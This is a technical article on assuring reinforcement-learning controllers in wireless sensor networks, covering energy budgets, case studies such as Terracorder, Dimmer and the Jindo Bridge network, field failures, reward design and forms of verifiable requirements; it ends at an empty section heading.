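# Assurance of learned controllers in distributed sensor networks

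## What does a learned controller in a sensor network decide?

A wireless sensor network is a group of small devices that measure their surroundings and send the measurements by radio. Engineers install them on bridges, in forests and drains, on farms and in office buildings. Each device, or node, has sensors, a processor, a radio, a battery and often a solar panel. A gateway collects the nodes' data and forwards it to a server. In many networks, the gateway also tells the nodes when to transmit. People normally write the rules a node follows for sleeping, measuring and transmitting. In some newer networks, a computer learns these rules by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The result is a policy, a rule that maps the controller's observations to its actions. The controller consists of the policy and the ordinary code that supplies it with observations and carries out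 the actions it selects.

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its requirements. Reading a hand-written rule provides some of that evidence, but a learned policy often can't be understood by reading it, so the evidence has to come from proofs, tests, safeguards around the policy and records of how it behaves once installed. Most of the strongest proof methods were developed for robots, vehicles and data networks. How useful they are for a sensor node depends on factors such as what the policy controls, what hardware it runs on and how often someone can get to the device.

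### Energy and maintenance

A node's processor is usually a microcontroller, a complete small computer on one chip. *Future of Edge AI in biodiversity monitoring* (Vuilliomenet, Jones and Wilson, 2026), a review of 82 studies of wildlife monitoring, describes chips that have kilobytes of memory and draw milliwatts of power. The AudioMoth, a sound recorder, costs about £50 and has 16 kB of memory. Sending data often takes more energy than computing on them.

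A bridge-monitoring node uses far more power awake than in deep sleep. Jeong, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *Active management of battery degradation in wireless sensor network*, assume that a node draws 425.5 milliwatts while measuring, 170.2 while idle and listening only for a wake-up call, and 0.4 in deep sleep. The radio accounts for 166.5 of the 170.2 milliwatts drawn while idle. Without sunshine, their battery of about 11 watt-hours would last about 26 hours of measuring, 65 hours of idling or, ignoring self-discharge, three years of deep sleep.

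Almost everything therefore depends on the duty cycle, the share of time a node spends awake. *Autonomous Management of Energy-Harvesting IoT Nodes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Murad, Kraemer and colleagues, 2019) observes that engineers often set it by hand for a whole family of devices and then leave it unchanged. A solar panel provides more energy but makes the duty cycle harder to choose. The usual aim is energy-neutral operation, in which a node consumes no more than it harvests, and the harvest varies from place to place and from day to day. Indoors, it also depends on when people switch the lights on. *ACES* (Fraternali, Balaji and colleagues, 2019) measured how long a small solar-powered building sensor runs in the dark. It lasts 9 hours if it sends a reading every 15 seconds, 34 hours at one a minute, and a little over six days at one every ten minutes. A node fixed at one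 reading a minute would run out of energy during a dark weekend, and it can then take hours to start sending again after the light returns.

Sending someone to replace batteries is expensive. Jeong and colleagues mention bridges in mountains, pipelines in deserts and offshore wind turbines, where a trip to replace one or two batteries makes no economic sense and operators would rather replace them all at once. *Structural health monitoring of a cable-stayed bridge using smart sensor technology* (Jang, Jo and colleagues, 2010) describes a network of 70 nodes on the deck, pylons and cables of the second Jindo Bridge in South Korea, which has a main span of 344 metres. The team gave solar panels to some of the nodes whose batteries were hard to reach. *Wireless Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure Comes of Age* (Spencer, Cho and Sim, 2011) reports that the team enlarged the network to 113 nodes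 in 2010, all running on sun or wind.

The rules on that bridge were written by hand and make a useful baseline. The network sleeps most of the time. A few sentry nodes wake at set times and briefly measure vibration or wind. If the reading passes a threshold, the sentry alerts the gateway, which wakes the whole network. A node whose battery voltage falls too low goes into deep sleep until it has recharged. An engineer can read these rules quickly and question whether the threshold is right.

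### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the controller reads the state at each step, a set of numbers that describes the situation, and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and is trained to make this reward large over the long run. Poirot (2020) notes in *Coordination and Self-Adaptive Communication Primitives for Low-Power Wireless Networks* that neither the system nor its designer knows the correct action. Assurance therefore can't rely on comparing the finished policy with a list of correct actions.

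In the building sensors of Fraternali and colleagues, the policy decides every 15 minutes how long a node sleeps between readings: 15 seconds, one minute, five minutes or 15 minutes. It bases this choice on the light level in ten steps, the stored energy in ten steps, and whether it is a weekday or a weekend, which gives 200 possible states. In training, the policy earns 3 points for the shortest sleep, 2 for the next, then 1, then none, and it loses 300 points if the energy store is empty. The designers chose 300 because a node can earn at most 288 points over a day's 96 decisions, and they wanted a single power failure to wipe out the whole day's gain. They wanted the node never to run out of energy, but the method only penalizes this and does not prevent it.

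Q-learning, the method in this example, keeps a table with one row for each state and one column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, with distant rewards counting for less. After each step, when the state has changed from s to s′ and a reward r has come in, the program corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

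The maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in the new state. The discount factor γ, here 0.99, sets how much future rewards count, and the learning rate α, here 0.1, sets how far one experience moves the entry. Suppose an entry stands at 100, the action earns 3 points and the best entry in the next row is 110. The target is then 3 + 0.99 × 110 = 111.9, and the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 101.19. After training, the policy is to find the row for the current state and take the action with the highest number.

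To fill the table, the program has to try actions that look bad. Fraternali and colleagues have it choose nine in ten actions at random at first, then shift in small steps towards always taking the best entry. With their settings, the shift takes 2,250 decisions, which is more than three weeks at four decisions an hour, and a real node would behave erratically for much of that time. They therefore trained the program in a simulator that replays recorded light levels, which took under half an hour on a desktop processor.

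Q-learning is proven to find the best possible policy if training visits every pair of state and action infinitely often. Fraternali and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not meet the proof's conditions and that some states may never occur in training. For such a state, the table keeps its initial values, and the policy still returns an action.

Tables also grow quickly. Each further measurement multiplies the number of rows, and a continuous quantity such as battery charge has to be divided into coarse steps. Murad and colleagues replace the table with a neural network, a formula that takes the state as its inputs and has many adjustable numbers, or weights. Each unit in the middle, or hidden, layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant of its own, and, in the most common design, passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output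 units form weighted sums of what the hidden units pass on. A deep Q-network has one output for each action, which replaces the table entry, and training adjusts the weights to move the output towards the same kind of target as in the formula above. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method that Murad and colleagues use, does not estimate table entries. Its network outputs probabilities for the actions, and training raises the probabilities of the more rewarding ones by a limited amount at a time. Both kinds of network produce an output for every possible input, including inputs quite unlike any in training, which is the reason for using them but also causes most of the difficulty in assuring them.

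### What it controls, where it runs, whether it keeps learning

Learned controllers in sensor networks differ in ways that matter for assurance, and it helps to keep three design choices apart.

Policies differ in what they control. A policy may control sensing, as in the building example. *Energy-Neutral Coverage Optimization by Joint Deployment and Scheduling in Ambient IoT Devices* (2026) describes one that chooses both the duty cycles of directional sensors and where to put them. A policy may instead control the radio, deciding which nodes transmit, when, and how many times to repeat a message. *A Survey of Freshness-Aware Wireless Networking with Reinforcement Learning* (Alibotaiken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers policies for sampling, scheduling and access to a shared channel, all of which aim to keep the receiver's data recent. Or the policy may move something physical, such as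 the valve of a stormwater pond. A bad decision about a valve can flood a street, while a bad decision about sensing loses a bird call or possibly the one vibration record that an engineer needed.

Another choice is where the policy runs. In the building deployment, a local server computes each action and a base station relays it to the node. The table takes up only 25 kB, so it could be stored on the node, where it would keep working if the connection failed. Murad and colleagues propose doing the heavy work of training on a server and running the finished policy on the node, which seems the most natural split for small hardware. *TinyRL* (2022) adds that moving policies onto microcontrollers avoids network delays that could make a control decision come too late. In *Energy Management and Wake-up for IoT Networks Powered by Energy Harvesting* (2025), a base station instead sets the duty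 cycle of every device. A central policy can take the whole network into account, but the reports it relies on may be stale and its commands may not arrive.

Designs also differ in whether the controller keeps learning after installation. Some designers train the policy once and freeze it. Fraternali and colleagues also tried retraining every day on the previous 24 hours of data, so that the policy follows changes in the building. In *Adaptive Scheduling* (2026), the device that receives the data learns during operation which sensors to ask for an update. Continued learning is attractive because light, weather and radio conditions change so much. But a test result describes the policy that was tested, and if the policy has changed since, anyone relying on the result needs a reason to think it still holds.

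### Terracorder: a table for each hour of the day

*Terracorder* (Millar, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) presents a battery-powered wildlife recorder with a camera, a microphone and an infrared motion sensor. The motion sensor stays on and triggers the camera. A learned policy decides how often to switch on the microphone, because recording draws about 32 milliamperes, compared with about 0.1 milliamperes for the whole device when asleep.

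The state is only the hour of the day. The action is the interval between wake-ups, from 3 seconds to half an hour. At each wake-up, the device records a tenth of a second of sound and checks it for bird calls with a simple frequency filter or a very small neural network. If it finds a call, it records until the call ends; otherwise it goes back to sleep. Millar and colleagues describe a table of 24 hours by 7 intervals that takes up about 3 kB, although their list of settings has only five intervals (3, 5, 60, 300 and 1,800 seconds). The reward for an hour is the number of wake-ups that found a call, minus a weight w times the number that did not.

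That weight reflects the operator's preferences. A 3-second interval means about 1,200 wake-ups an hour. If 40 of them find a bird, the hour scores about 28 with w at 0.01 and −18 with w at 0.05. This seemingly small change in w decides whether the device listens closely at dawn or mostly sleeps through it. Battery level does not appear in the state, so the table prescribes the same schedule for a full battery and a nearly flat one. Any protection against running down has to come from the surrounding code.

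Owners can fill the table before installation using earlier recordings, or let the device start from a cautious schedule and learn on site. They can also combine the two and update the table later if detections decline. A device that keeps learning has to keep experimenting, and with the published settings it makes at least one choice in ten at random.

### Dimmer: a small neural network that tunes the radio

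*Dimmer* (Poirot and Landsiedel, 2020) uses a learned policy to set the number of times, N, that nodes repeat a message, from 0 to 8. Its protocol spreads messages by flooding, in which every node that hears a message repeats it at almost exactly the same moment, until the whole network has it. More repetitions help the message get through interference but keep the radios on for longer.

A coordinator, which does the scheduling part of a gateway's job, runs the network in rounds of a few seconds. It first sends out the schedule and the current N. Each node then sends its data in turn, adding two bytes that report how long its radio has been on and what share of the expected packets it has received. After the last turn, the coordinator feeds these reports into its neural network, which has 31 inputs and outputs one of three actions: lower N by one, keep it, or raise it by one.

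| Input | Number | Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-on time of the ten least reliable nodes | 10 | 0 to 20 ms becomes −1 to 1 |
| Share of packets received by the same ten nodes | 10 | 50% to 100% becomes −1 to 1; anything below 50% is −1 |
| Current N | 9 | one input for each value from 0 to 8, with only the current one switched on |
| Losses in each of the last two rounds | 2 | −1 if any packet was lost, otherwise 1 |

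Taking only the ten worst nodes keeps the number of inputs fixed, so the same policy can serve networks of different sizes. A node that fails to report is treated as if it had received nothing and kept its radio on all the time. Using the same N for every node is also a simplification. Choosing N separately for each of the 18 nodes in the test network would give 9¹⁸ possible settings, about 10¹⁷, many of which would break communication altogether.

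A round without losses receives a reward of 1 − 0.3 × N/8, where N is the number of repetitions, and any other round receives 0. The reward for a loss-free round is 0.89 with three repetitions and 0.70 with eight. Any loss-free round therefore scores far above any round with a loss, as a network operator would probably want. However, the reward does not distinguish between degrees of failure, so a round with one missing packet scores the same as a complete blackout.

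Between inputs and outputs sits a single hidden layer of 30 units. The number of adjustable values follows directly:

- 31 × 30 = 930 weights from the inputs to the hidden units, plus 30 constants
- 30 × 3 = 90 weights from the hidden units to the outputs, plus 3 constants

The total is 1,053 values, which take 2,106 bytes at two bytes each. This matches the 2.1 kB that Poirot and Landsiedel give. The coordinator is an old sensor node with a 4 MHz processor and 10 kB of working memory, and it takes 90 milliseconds to make one decision. Its hardware cannot handle fractions, so the program stores every number as an integer with two implied decimal places.

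Dimmer's neural network was trained on a larger computer for 200,000 steps, using recordings of real radio traffic under controlled jamming. Its 1,053 parameters then stay fixed, but another part of Dimmer keeps learning. When there is no interference, nodes take turns testing whether the sensor network can do without their repetitions. Each node keeps one weight for repeating and one for staying quiet, uses them to choose at random, and adjusts them according to whether packets go missing. A turn lasts ten rounds, so a pass through 18 nodes with four-second rounds takes 12 minutes. Assurance of Dimmer as a whole therefore has to cover both the fixed policy and the one that changes during operation.

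### The Jindo Bridge: one policy for 112 nodes

Jeong and colleagues used the layout of the real bridge network in a simulation to test whether a learned policy at the gateway could run the network better than rules that manage each battery separately. The policy has not controlled the real network. Every three hours, the gateway puts each node into active mode, idle mode or deep sleep. Only active nodes can notice an event and wake the others, so this choice also determines how well the network can detect a passing typhoon or an overloaded truck.

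For each node, the policy receives four numbers: battery charge, current mode, the change in charge since the last decision, and accumulated battery wear. With 112 nodes, it has 448 inputs. There are 3¹¹², or roughly 10⁵³, possible combinations of orders, too many for a table. Jeong and colleagues trained the policy with PPO on 20,000 simulated months, using solar records for the site from 2013 to 2017 and random variation in how much sun each node gets.

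The reward grows with the share of nodes that are active and have enough charge, and it includes a penalty for uneven wear, because batteries that wear evenly can all be replaced in one maintenance trip. With the published weights, a three-hour step with every node active adds 0.025. The penalty is 0.05 times the spread in wear, expressed as a fraction of the wear on the most worn battery, so a spread of one half would cancel the benefit of keeping every node active. The reward has no term for recording a typhoon. It uses the number of active nodes as a proxy, on the reasonable but unproved assumption that more sensors give better information about the bridge.

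In the simulation, orders can also be lost. The probability that an order from the gateway reaches a node falls exponentially with distance. At 300 metres, about the greatest distance on this bridge, it is e^(−0.3), or 74 percent. An order takes effect only if it arrives, so the network may not do what the policy chose, even when no hardware has failed.

Jeong and colleagues trained separate controllers for networks of 16, 56 and 112 nodes because the number of outputs depends on the number of nodes. The largest controller is big for this field. If seven of its eight main layers are of the standard kind, those seven together hold about a million weights, roughly a thousand times as many as Dimmer has.

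### What inspection by hand would involve

A person can read Terracorder's policy directly from its table. Picking the highest number in each of the 24 rows gives a timetable that a biologist could check against what she knows of the dawn chorus. She could not predict from it how long the battery will last, because that depends on how many birds call. If the device keeps learning, she would also have to read the table again as it changes.

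Reading Dimmer's weights doesn't reveal how it decides, although its 1,053 numbers would fit on a page or two. No single weight corresponds to a rule like "raise N when two nodes lose packets". Each of the 30 hidden units combines all 31 inputs, then either passes on a value or outputs zero. For any one pattern of active and inactive units, the network's outputs are weighted sums of the inputs, which a person could work out by hand. There are up to 2³⁰ such patterns, about a billion, each with its own sums. Many of them probably never occur in practice, but finding out which ones do requires a computer.

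Listing every situation and looking up the action also fails, because there are too many situations. If each of the two measurements in a node's report takes one byte, the reports of ten nodes can combine in more than 10³⁰ ways. Poirot and Landsiedel gave up on a table for this reason, and an inspector who wanted to write one out afterwards would have the same problem. Neither method is workable for the Jindo policy, which has 448 inputs and a million weights.

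The remaining obstacle is that an operator can't attach a debugger to a node on a bridge cable or in a rainforest, or read its full logs, as they could with a program on a server. The node provides only what it sends by radio, and transmitting often uses more of the battery than anything else the node does. Spencer and colleagues recall a network on the Golden Gate Bridge that needed about ten hours to collect 80 seconds of measurements from 56 nodes. A full record of what each policy received and chose would compete with the measurements for this limited capacity, so an operator trying to find out why a node went silent may have only a battery voltage and a timestamp.

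## What can go wrong, and what should be required?

A learned controller depends on the same batteries, radios, clocks and gateways as a hand-written one, so it is exposed to the same failures. Engineers have documented these failures for about twenty years, mostly in networks without learned control. Training can also produce a policy that earns a high reward while doing something the operator does not want.

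### Two early deployments

*Fidelity and Yield in a Volcano Monitoring Sensor Network* (Werner-Allen, Lorincz and colleagues, 2006) describes 16 nodes that spent up to 19 days in August 2005 on Reventador, an active volcano in Ecuador. Each node measured ground movement and sound 100 times a second and reported an event when a short-term average of the signal rose far enough above a long-term one. When 30 percent of the active nodes reported an event within ten seconds, a laptop several kilometres away requested the most recent minute of data from every node.

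The network recorded 229 events, all apparently real, but it missed far more. On one day with good comparison data, a seismologist found 589 events in the records of more sensitive instruments installed beside the nodes, while the network had reported seven. Even among the stronger events that happened while it was operating, it detected only about 5 percent. Werner-Allen and colleagues mostly blamed the detection settings, which they had chosen from experience at a different volcano and did not adjust on site. The designers also expected eruptions to be rare, so they had the nodes stop measuring while sending data, and the nodes missed some eruptions that came in quick succession. For the median recorded event, 68.5 percent of the active nodes delivered their full minute of data.

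The longest outage began when the team sent a reboot command to fix a clock fault. A bug that had not shown up in the laboratory made every node restart repeatedly, and the network was down for three days, until the team hiked back and reprogrammed the nodes by hand. Excluding that outage, the nodes were up 96 percent of the time. The base station was less reliable, mainly because of power cuts.

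*Murphy Loves Potatoes* (Langendoen, Baggio and Visser, 2006) describes a deployment that went worse. About 100 nodes were meant to measure temperature and humidity in a Dutch potato field so that the farmer would know when a fungal disease threatened the crop. The first batteries ran out after four days, apparently because a program for distributing software updates kept the nodes awake. After a restart, 97 nodes ran for about three weeks, and each should have sent a message every ten minutes. The gateway received 5,874 messages, about 2 percent of the number expected.

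Each node was also supposed to keep its own copy of the data, but a bug made every write to storage fail without an error message. The storage function had passed when tested on its own. The people who chose the gateway's solar panel assumed that its Wi-Fi would switch on once every ten minutes, but the programmers left it on permanently. The gateway therefore lost power some time after midnight and came back a few hours after sunrise, missing dawn, when humidity peaks and the farmer most needs the data.

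Hardware and radio protocols have improved since then. In *Experiences with Sub-Arctic Sensor Network Deployment*, Pappinisseri Puluckul and Weyn (2024) consider such networks relatively easy to install and maintain today, and one of their networks in Iceland has run for three years with little attention. But recent reports, including theirs, still describe flat batteries, failed gateways and wrong clocks.

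### A reward that differs from the aim

Terracorder, the wildlife recorder, earns one point for each wake-up that finds a bird call and loses w points for each that finds nothing. Suppose an hour contains 20 calls of 3 seconds each, spread at random, and the owner has set w to 0.02. These numbers are illustrative, although 3 seconds is the average event length Millar and colleagues use.

The calls fill 60 of the hour's 3,600 seconds, so any one wake-up has a 1 in 60 chance of finding a call. On average it earns 1/60 of a point and loses 0.02 × 59/60, a net loss of 0.003. The reward for the hour is this loss multiplied by the number of wake-ups:

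| Interval | Wake-ups in the hour | Calls found, on average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1,200 | 20 | −3.6 |
| 5 seconds | 720 | 12 | −2.16 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 1 | −0.18 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 0.2 | −0.036 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 0.03 | −0.006 |

Training will therefore favour the half-hour interval, which misses nearly every call. The program is working correctly, since this interval gets the best available score. At 24 calls an hour, the average wake-up's net reward is slightly positive, and the best interval jumps from 30 minutes to 3 seconds. A biologist might well want something in between, but no intermediate interval ever scores highest with this reward.

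The node then gets almost no evidence of what it missed. Waking twice an hour, it finds a call about once in 30 such hours, so the forest appears quiet in its log. If the number of calls tripled, it would find one every ten hours, which would be hard to distinguish from the earlier rate over a day or two. Only something outside the learned schedule, such as a second recorder or occasional random wake-ups, could reveal the loss.

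The owner can avoid these problems by tuning w, which Millar and colleagues allow to differ for each hour. Using recordings from a rainforest in Borneo, they trained the scheduler on one day and tested it on the next. It detected 85.3 percent of events and raised the estimated battery life to 1.07 years, from 0.69 years when waking every 3 seconds. But the result depends on the owner's choice of w, and it is hard to see from the formula alone that 0.02 is a bad choice for a quiet hour. The reward also counts every detection, whether or not a bird caused it. The simpler of the two detectors can respond to any sound in the right frequency range, so a policy could learn to wake the sensor for insects.

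*Design and Comparison of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Energy Management* (Rioual, Le Moullec and colleagues, 2021) compared five rewards in week-long simulations of a heart-rate sensor worn on the chest that harvests energy from the wearer's movement. One reward multiplied the measurement rate by the remaining battery charge, which has the advantage of leaving no weight to tune. The resulting policy used more energy when the wearer was resting and the harvester supplied 2.4 microwatts than when the wearer was walking and it supplied 180 microwatts. Another reward counted only energy use. The policy trained on it did not distinguish between activities and ended the week with more than 75 percent of the battery's charge, much of which it could have spent on measurements.

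Both rewards look sensible as written. All five policies kept the node running for the full week, so a test that checked only whether it stayed on would have passed them all.

### Exhausted batteries

Calculated battery lifetimes tend to be too long. Pappinisseri Puluckul and Weyn measured that their Icelandic nodes consume about 69 joules a day, and used the battery's rated capacity of 19 ampere-hours to calculate a lifetime of 9.7 years. But that rating assumes a larger current and a temperature of 20 °C. At 2 milliamperes, the data sheet lists only about 11 ampere-hours, which would shorten the calculated lifetime to about 5.6 years, and cold reduces it further. Some nodes stopped sending after about two and a half years.

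Nodes with the same specification can also drain their batteries at different rates. *LoRIS* (Pandey, Gray and colleagues, 2026) reports on 850 sensors in hotels and student housing in Australia and Slovenia, part of a network that has operated since 2022. Among 13 temperature sensors with the same battery, software and one-minute reporting interval, most had flat batteries after 18 to 20 months, but some ran down noticeably faster than others, probably because of differences in radio conditions and hardware.

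A learned policy is usually trained with a simulated battery. If the simulated battery holds 19 ampere-hours and the real one holds 11, the policy learns to use energy that the real battery can't store. Training may also include little experience of critically low charge, when the policy's decisions matter most. When Rioual and colleagues simulated a solar-powered buoy, the charge never fell far enough for the program to learn what to do at a critical level, and they had to repeat the simulation with a smaller battery.

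A flat battery in one node can stop other parts of a system from working. *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (2026) describes a system that predicts temperatures in a cold chain, the refrigerated route of goods from producer to customer. A flat sensor battery halted its predictions for 16.9 hours. The software starts each prediction when a message arrives from one supplementary sensor, so losing that sensor stops all predictions, even if the main sensor still works. A controller that waits for a particular reading before it decides would have the same weakness, however good its policy is.

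### Faulty and falsified readings

A policy acts on what the sensors report. *The Sheaf Laplacian* (2026), a paper on combining data from many sensors, treats noise, faults and deliberate attacks as normal conditions in such networks. Clock faults are easy to overlook because people seldom think of clocks as sensors. On the volcano, a software bug occasionally gave a node a false time. The clock synchronization program did not check the times it received, so one node could disrupt the other nodes' clocks. Werner-Allen and colleagues later had to discard 7.8 percent of the time reports, which had a median error of 8.1 hours. Pandey and colleagues found a few records from 2025 dated 2105.

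When a network only collects data, someone can correct such errors afterwards, but a controller will already have acted on them. Terracorder's policy observes only the hour, so if its clock were eight hours slow, it would follow its 10 p.m. schedule at 6 a.m.

An attacker could exploit the way a policy selects its inputs. Dimmer, which sets how often nodes repeat radio messages, uses the reports of the ten least reliable nodes. A node that falsely reports very poor reception would always be among the ten, however large the network is. This might cause the policy to keep repetitions high and drain every node's batteries. Nobody seems to have tested this attack on Dimmer, so it is unknown how much one false report would change the policy's output.

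### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in training and in use. The volcano network had a very similar problem, although it used no learning, because its settings came from another volcano. When Werner-Allen and colleagues ran the same detection rule and settings on data from the better instruments, the rule still found only 101 of the 589 events.

Seasons cause much of the shift outdoors. *FORTE* (2025), which describes a forest monitoring system in Austria, reports that packet losses rise in spring, probably because the vegetation gets denser. At one of the Icelandic sites, reception dips twice a year, in summer when spruce trees between the nodes and the gateway are growing and in winter when snow buries the nodes. A radio policy trained on a few weeks of recordings from either place would soon have to operate in conditions absent from those recordings.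 Terracorder's training data covers a single day, so seasonal changes in birdsong may cause the same problem.

Letting the policy continue to learn helps, but it can also cause the policy to lose useful behaviour. In the first buoy simulation, the program learned to adjust its measurements to the battery's daily rise and fall in charge. The charge then climbed to levels the program had little experience of. By the time it fell again, new experience had overwritten the old, and the program no longer made these adjustments. The behaviour returned around the sixteenth day.

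### Silence that looks like calm

Many networks save energy by transmitting only when something happens. In *Improving the Dependability of Sensornets*, Fairbairn, Bate and Stankovic point out that when a fire detection network is silent, the operator cannot easily tell whether there is no fire or the system has failed. A learned controller makes this worse because it may have put the node to sleep, a third possible cause of silence that leaves no broken part to find.

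Regular reports make a gap visible, but don't guarantee a quick repair. In January 2026, someone accidentally unplugged a gateway serving 235 sensors in the network that Pandey and colleagues run, and data from those sensors stopped for two months. In Iceland, a damaged battery took a gateway offline in November 2023. It stayed offline for more than five months because the team could not get a heavy replacement to the site through the snow. Pappinisseri Puluckul and Weyn think falling reception before their outages may have been a warning they missed.

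Which sensors go silent together gives some indication of the cause. Hotel guests sometimes throw sensors away or take them home. Pandey and colleagues recognise this because one sensor stops permanently while its neighbours keep working, whereas a failed gateway silences many at once. Theft or vandalism can remove a large share of a network's nodes. *A LoRa-based Energy-efficient Sensing System for Urban Data Collection* (2024) reports the loss of 5 of 16 nodes in two city squares within two months.

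### How much a failure matters

The least serious failures only lose research data. A missing night of birdsong matters little and a missing season may ruin a study, but nobody gets hurt. A failure in the potato network could have done more harm, because its data were meant to guide spraying and the disease it monitored can destroy a whole region's harvest. In a fire-detection network, a late alarm can lead to deaths. Even so, Fairbairn and colleagues note that their network cannot harm anyone directly, because it cannot act on the physical world. A controller that operates a stormwater valve can do direct harm, since a wrong command may cause a flood.

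The same fault can fall anywhere on this scale, depending on when it happens and how much spare data the network collects. Losing an hour of data from a bridge hardly matters on a calm day, but during a typhoon that data may be the only record engineers will get. The Icelandic nodes send four readings an hour although the scientists need only one, so the network can lose many messages before anyone's work suffers.

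Fairbairn and colleagues adopt a definition in which a dependable system avoids failures that are "more frequent or more severe than is acceptable". The people affected should decide what is acceptable, and they have to state it in a form that someone can check.

### Why there is no answer key

A list of correct actions would be far too long for most policies, and nobody could write one even for Terracorder, which has only 24 situations. Whether it was right to sleep from six to seven depends on how many birds called during that hour and on whether the device will need that energy in November, which in turn depends on everything the policy does until then. It also depends on w, and reasonable biologists could disagree about its value.

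Comparing a network's records with those of other instruments can show which events it missed, but not which action a node should have taken. The seismologist on the volcano project could identify the missed events for one day, when the comparison instruments were recording clean data. At times, power and software failures also interrupted those instruments or corrupted their records. When a node has to choose between measuring now and saving energy for tomorrow, nobody observes what would have followed from the other choice.

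A requirement rules out behaviour that the operator could not accept, but it does not specify the correct action in each situation. The policy can select any behaviour that the requirement allows.

### Three forms of requirement

In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) classify work in the field by whether a requirement concerns one decision or many, and by whether it must hold without exception or only with some probability. Their examples come mainly from robot navigation, but the same types of requirement apply to sensor networks with little change.

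A single-decision property concerns one output of the policy. Given a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, it requires that no input in X leads to an output in Y. For Dimmer, an operator might require that the policy never lowers the number of repetitions, N, when reception is very poor. X would contain every input in which the ten worst nodes received at most half their packets and the last two rounds both had losses, whatever the radio-on times and current N. Y would contain every output that ranks "lower N" first. A program can check this property by examining the policy alone, because the property doesn't involve weather or radio waves.

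Other requirements concern whole histories, meaning everything that happens from the start onwards. A policy can pass a check on each decision and still fail over time, because its actions change later situations and small errors can add up. For example, a node on the Jindo Bridge with half its charge left and no sun can measure for about 13 more hours. If it decides every three hours to stay active for another three, the first four decisions do no harm, but the battery runs out during the fifth period.

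Temporal logic is a notation for such requirements. It adds words about time, such as "always" and "eventually", to ordinary logic. Fairbairn and colleagues want the operator to hear of a fire within a set time, which they take to be one minute. In temporal logic, this becomes:

G ( fire → F≤60 alarm )

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F≤60 means "at some moment within the next 60 seconds". The formula means that at every moment, if there is a fire, the alarm reaches the operator within 60 seconds. The time limit is essential because without it, an alarm that arrived a year later would satisfy the formula, and nobody could identify a violation from a log, since the alarm might still come.

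The last form of requirement sets a probability for either a single decision or a history. Sensor networks often need it because sunshine, animals and radio links are uncertain. Pandey and colleagues' sensors delivered 80.9 percent of their messages on average, so they would not meet a requirement that every message arrive. An operator could instead require at least a 99 percent probability that one or more of three alarm messages arrives. If each message independently had an 80.9 percent chance of arriving, that probability would be 99.3 percent, which narrowly meets the requirement.

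But that calculation assumes that every sensor achieves the same delivery rate and that losses are independent. Sensors with the weakest signals delivered about 48 percent of messages on average, which gives only an 86 percent chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. Losses are also not independent, since an unplugged gateway blocks all three attempts. A probability requirement therefore has to specify whether it applies to all messages in the network, each node separately or each month of the year, because a good average across the network can hide a node with poor delivery.

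The failures above translate into requirements like these, with illustrative thresholds:

| Failure | Possible requirement | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Reward differs from aim | In any week, the node finds at least 80% of the calls that a continuous recorder would find, with 95% probability | Probability |
| Exhausted battery | The charge never falls below 10% | Whole history |
| False reading | In a listed set of normal situations, no value reported by one node can make the policy open the valve fully | Single decision |
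| Distribution shift | When inputs leave the range covered in training, a simple, trusted fallback controller takes over within one decision | Whole history |
| Silence | The operator receives a warning within two hours of a node's last message | Whole history |

The silence requirement works only if healthy nodes send something at least every two hours, which uses energy. It also needs to be paired with a requirement, which Fairbairn and colleagues include, that the operator learns within a set time when the monitoring itself has failed. Their requirement that the network must tolerate anomalies is too vague to check until someone specifies which anomalies, and what the network must still do while they last.

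Requirements also have to work as a set. A node that always sleeps meets a requirement to keep its battery charged, at least until the battery ages, and an alarm that never stops ringing satisfies the fire formula. Each requirement needs another to balance it, such as a minimum number of measurements a day or a limit on false alarms. Even then, a check covers only the properties someone thought to specify. Coronato and Testa (2013), in *Approaches of Wireless Sensor Network Dependability Assessment*, make a similar point about model checking, a method that searches every state of a mathematical model. It can establish whether a stated property still holds after a node crashes, but not what else the network will do.

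## Can the policy be made simple enough to read?

An operator who can read a whole policy can check some requirements without a proof tool. Engineers can sometimes choose a simpler kind of policy than a neural network from the start, or train a network and then build a simpler policy that imitates it. The loss in performance ranges from none to nearly total, depending on the task.

### Tables

Terracorder's 24-by-7 table is about as readable as a learned policy gets. A greenhouse light controller comes close. *A TinyML Reinforcement Learning Approach for Energy-Efficient Light Control* (Salem, Cuevas Perez and Rabia, 2025) describes a program that runs Q-learning on an ESP32, a cheap microcontroller that reads a light sensor and sets the brightness of an LED. The program sorts the readings into 64 light states, and at every step it earns 1 point if the light is in the target range and loses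 1 otherwise. Salem and colleagues ran ten training trials for each of 13 target levels.

A grower knows roughly what a correct table looks like. The LED should get brighter when the light is below the target and dimmer when it is above. If each target has its own 64 rows, she has 832 rows to check, and any row that breaks this pattern is easy to spot. The check seems worthwhile because the training was suspiciously fast. The median trial took about 3,300 steps in less than 75 milliseconds, or some 44,000 steps a second. Light sensors of this type usually need tens of milliseconds to respond, so many updates may have used readings that did not yet reflect the last change in brightness.

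The table is only part of the controller. Ordinary code smooths the readings before the program looks up a row, and Salem and colleagues credit this smoothing with preventing oscillations. Someone who read only the table could not tell whether the LED would flicker as clouds passed.

*RL-ASL* (2026) describes how to train nodes to decide when their radios should listen. Each node has its own table, which becomes read-only after training, so an inspector has to read it only once. But a network of 100 nodes would have 100 tables. A single table can also become too long to read. If the greenhouse controller used temperature and humidity as well, each in 64 steps, the table for one target would grow from 64 rows to 262,144.

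### Policies of known shape

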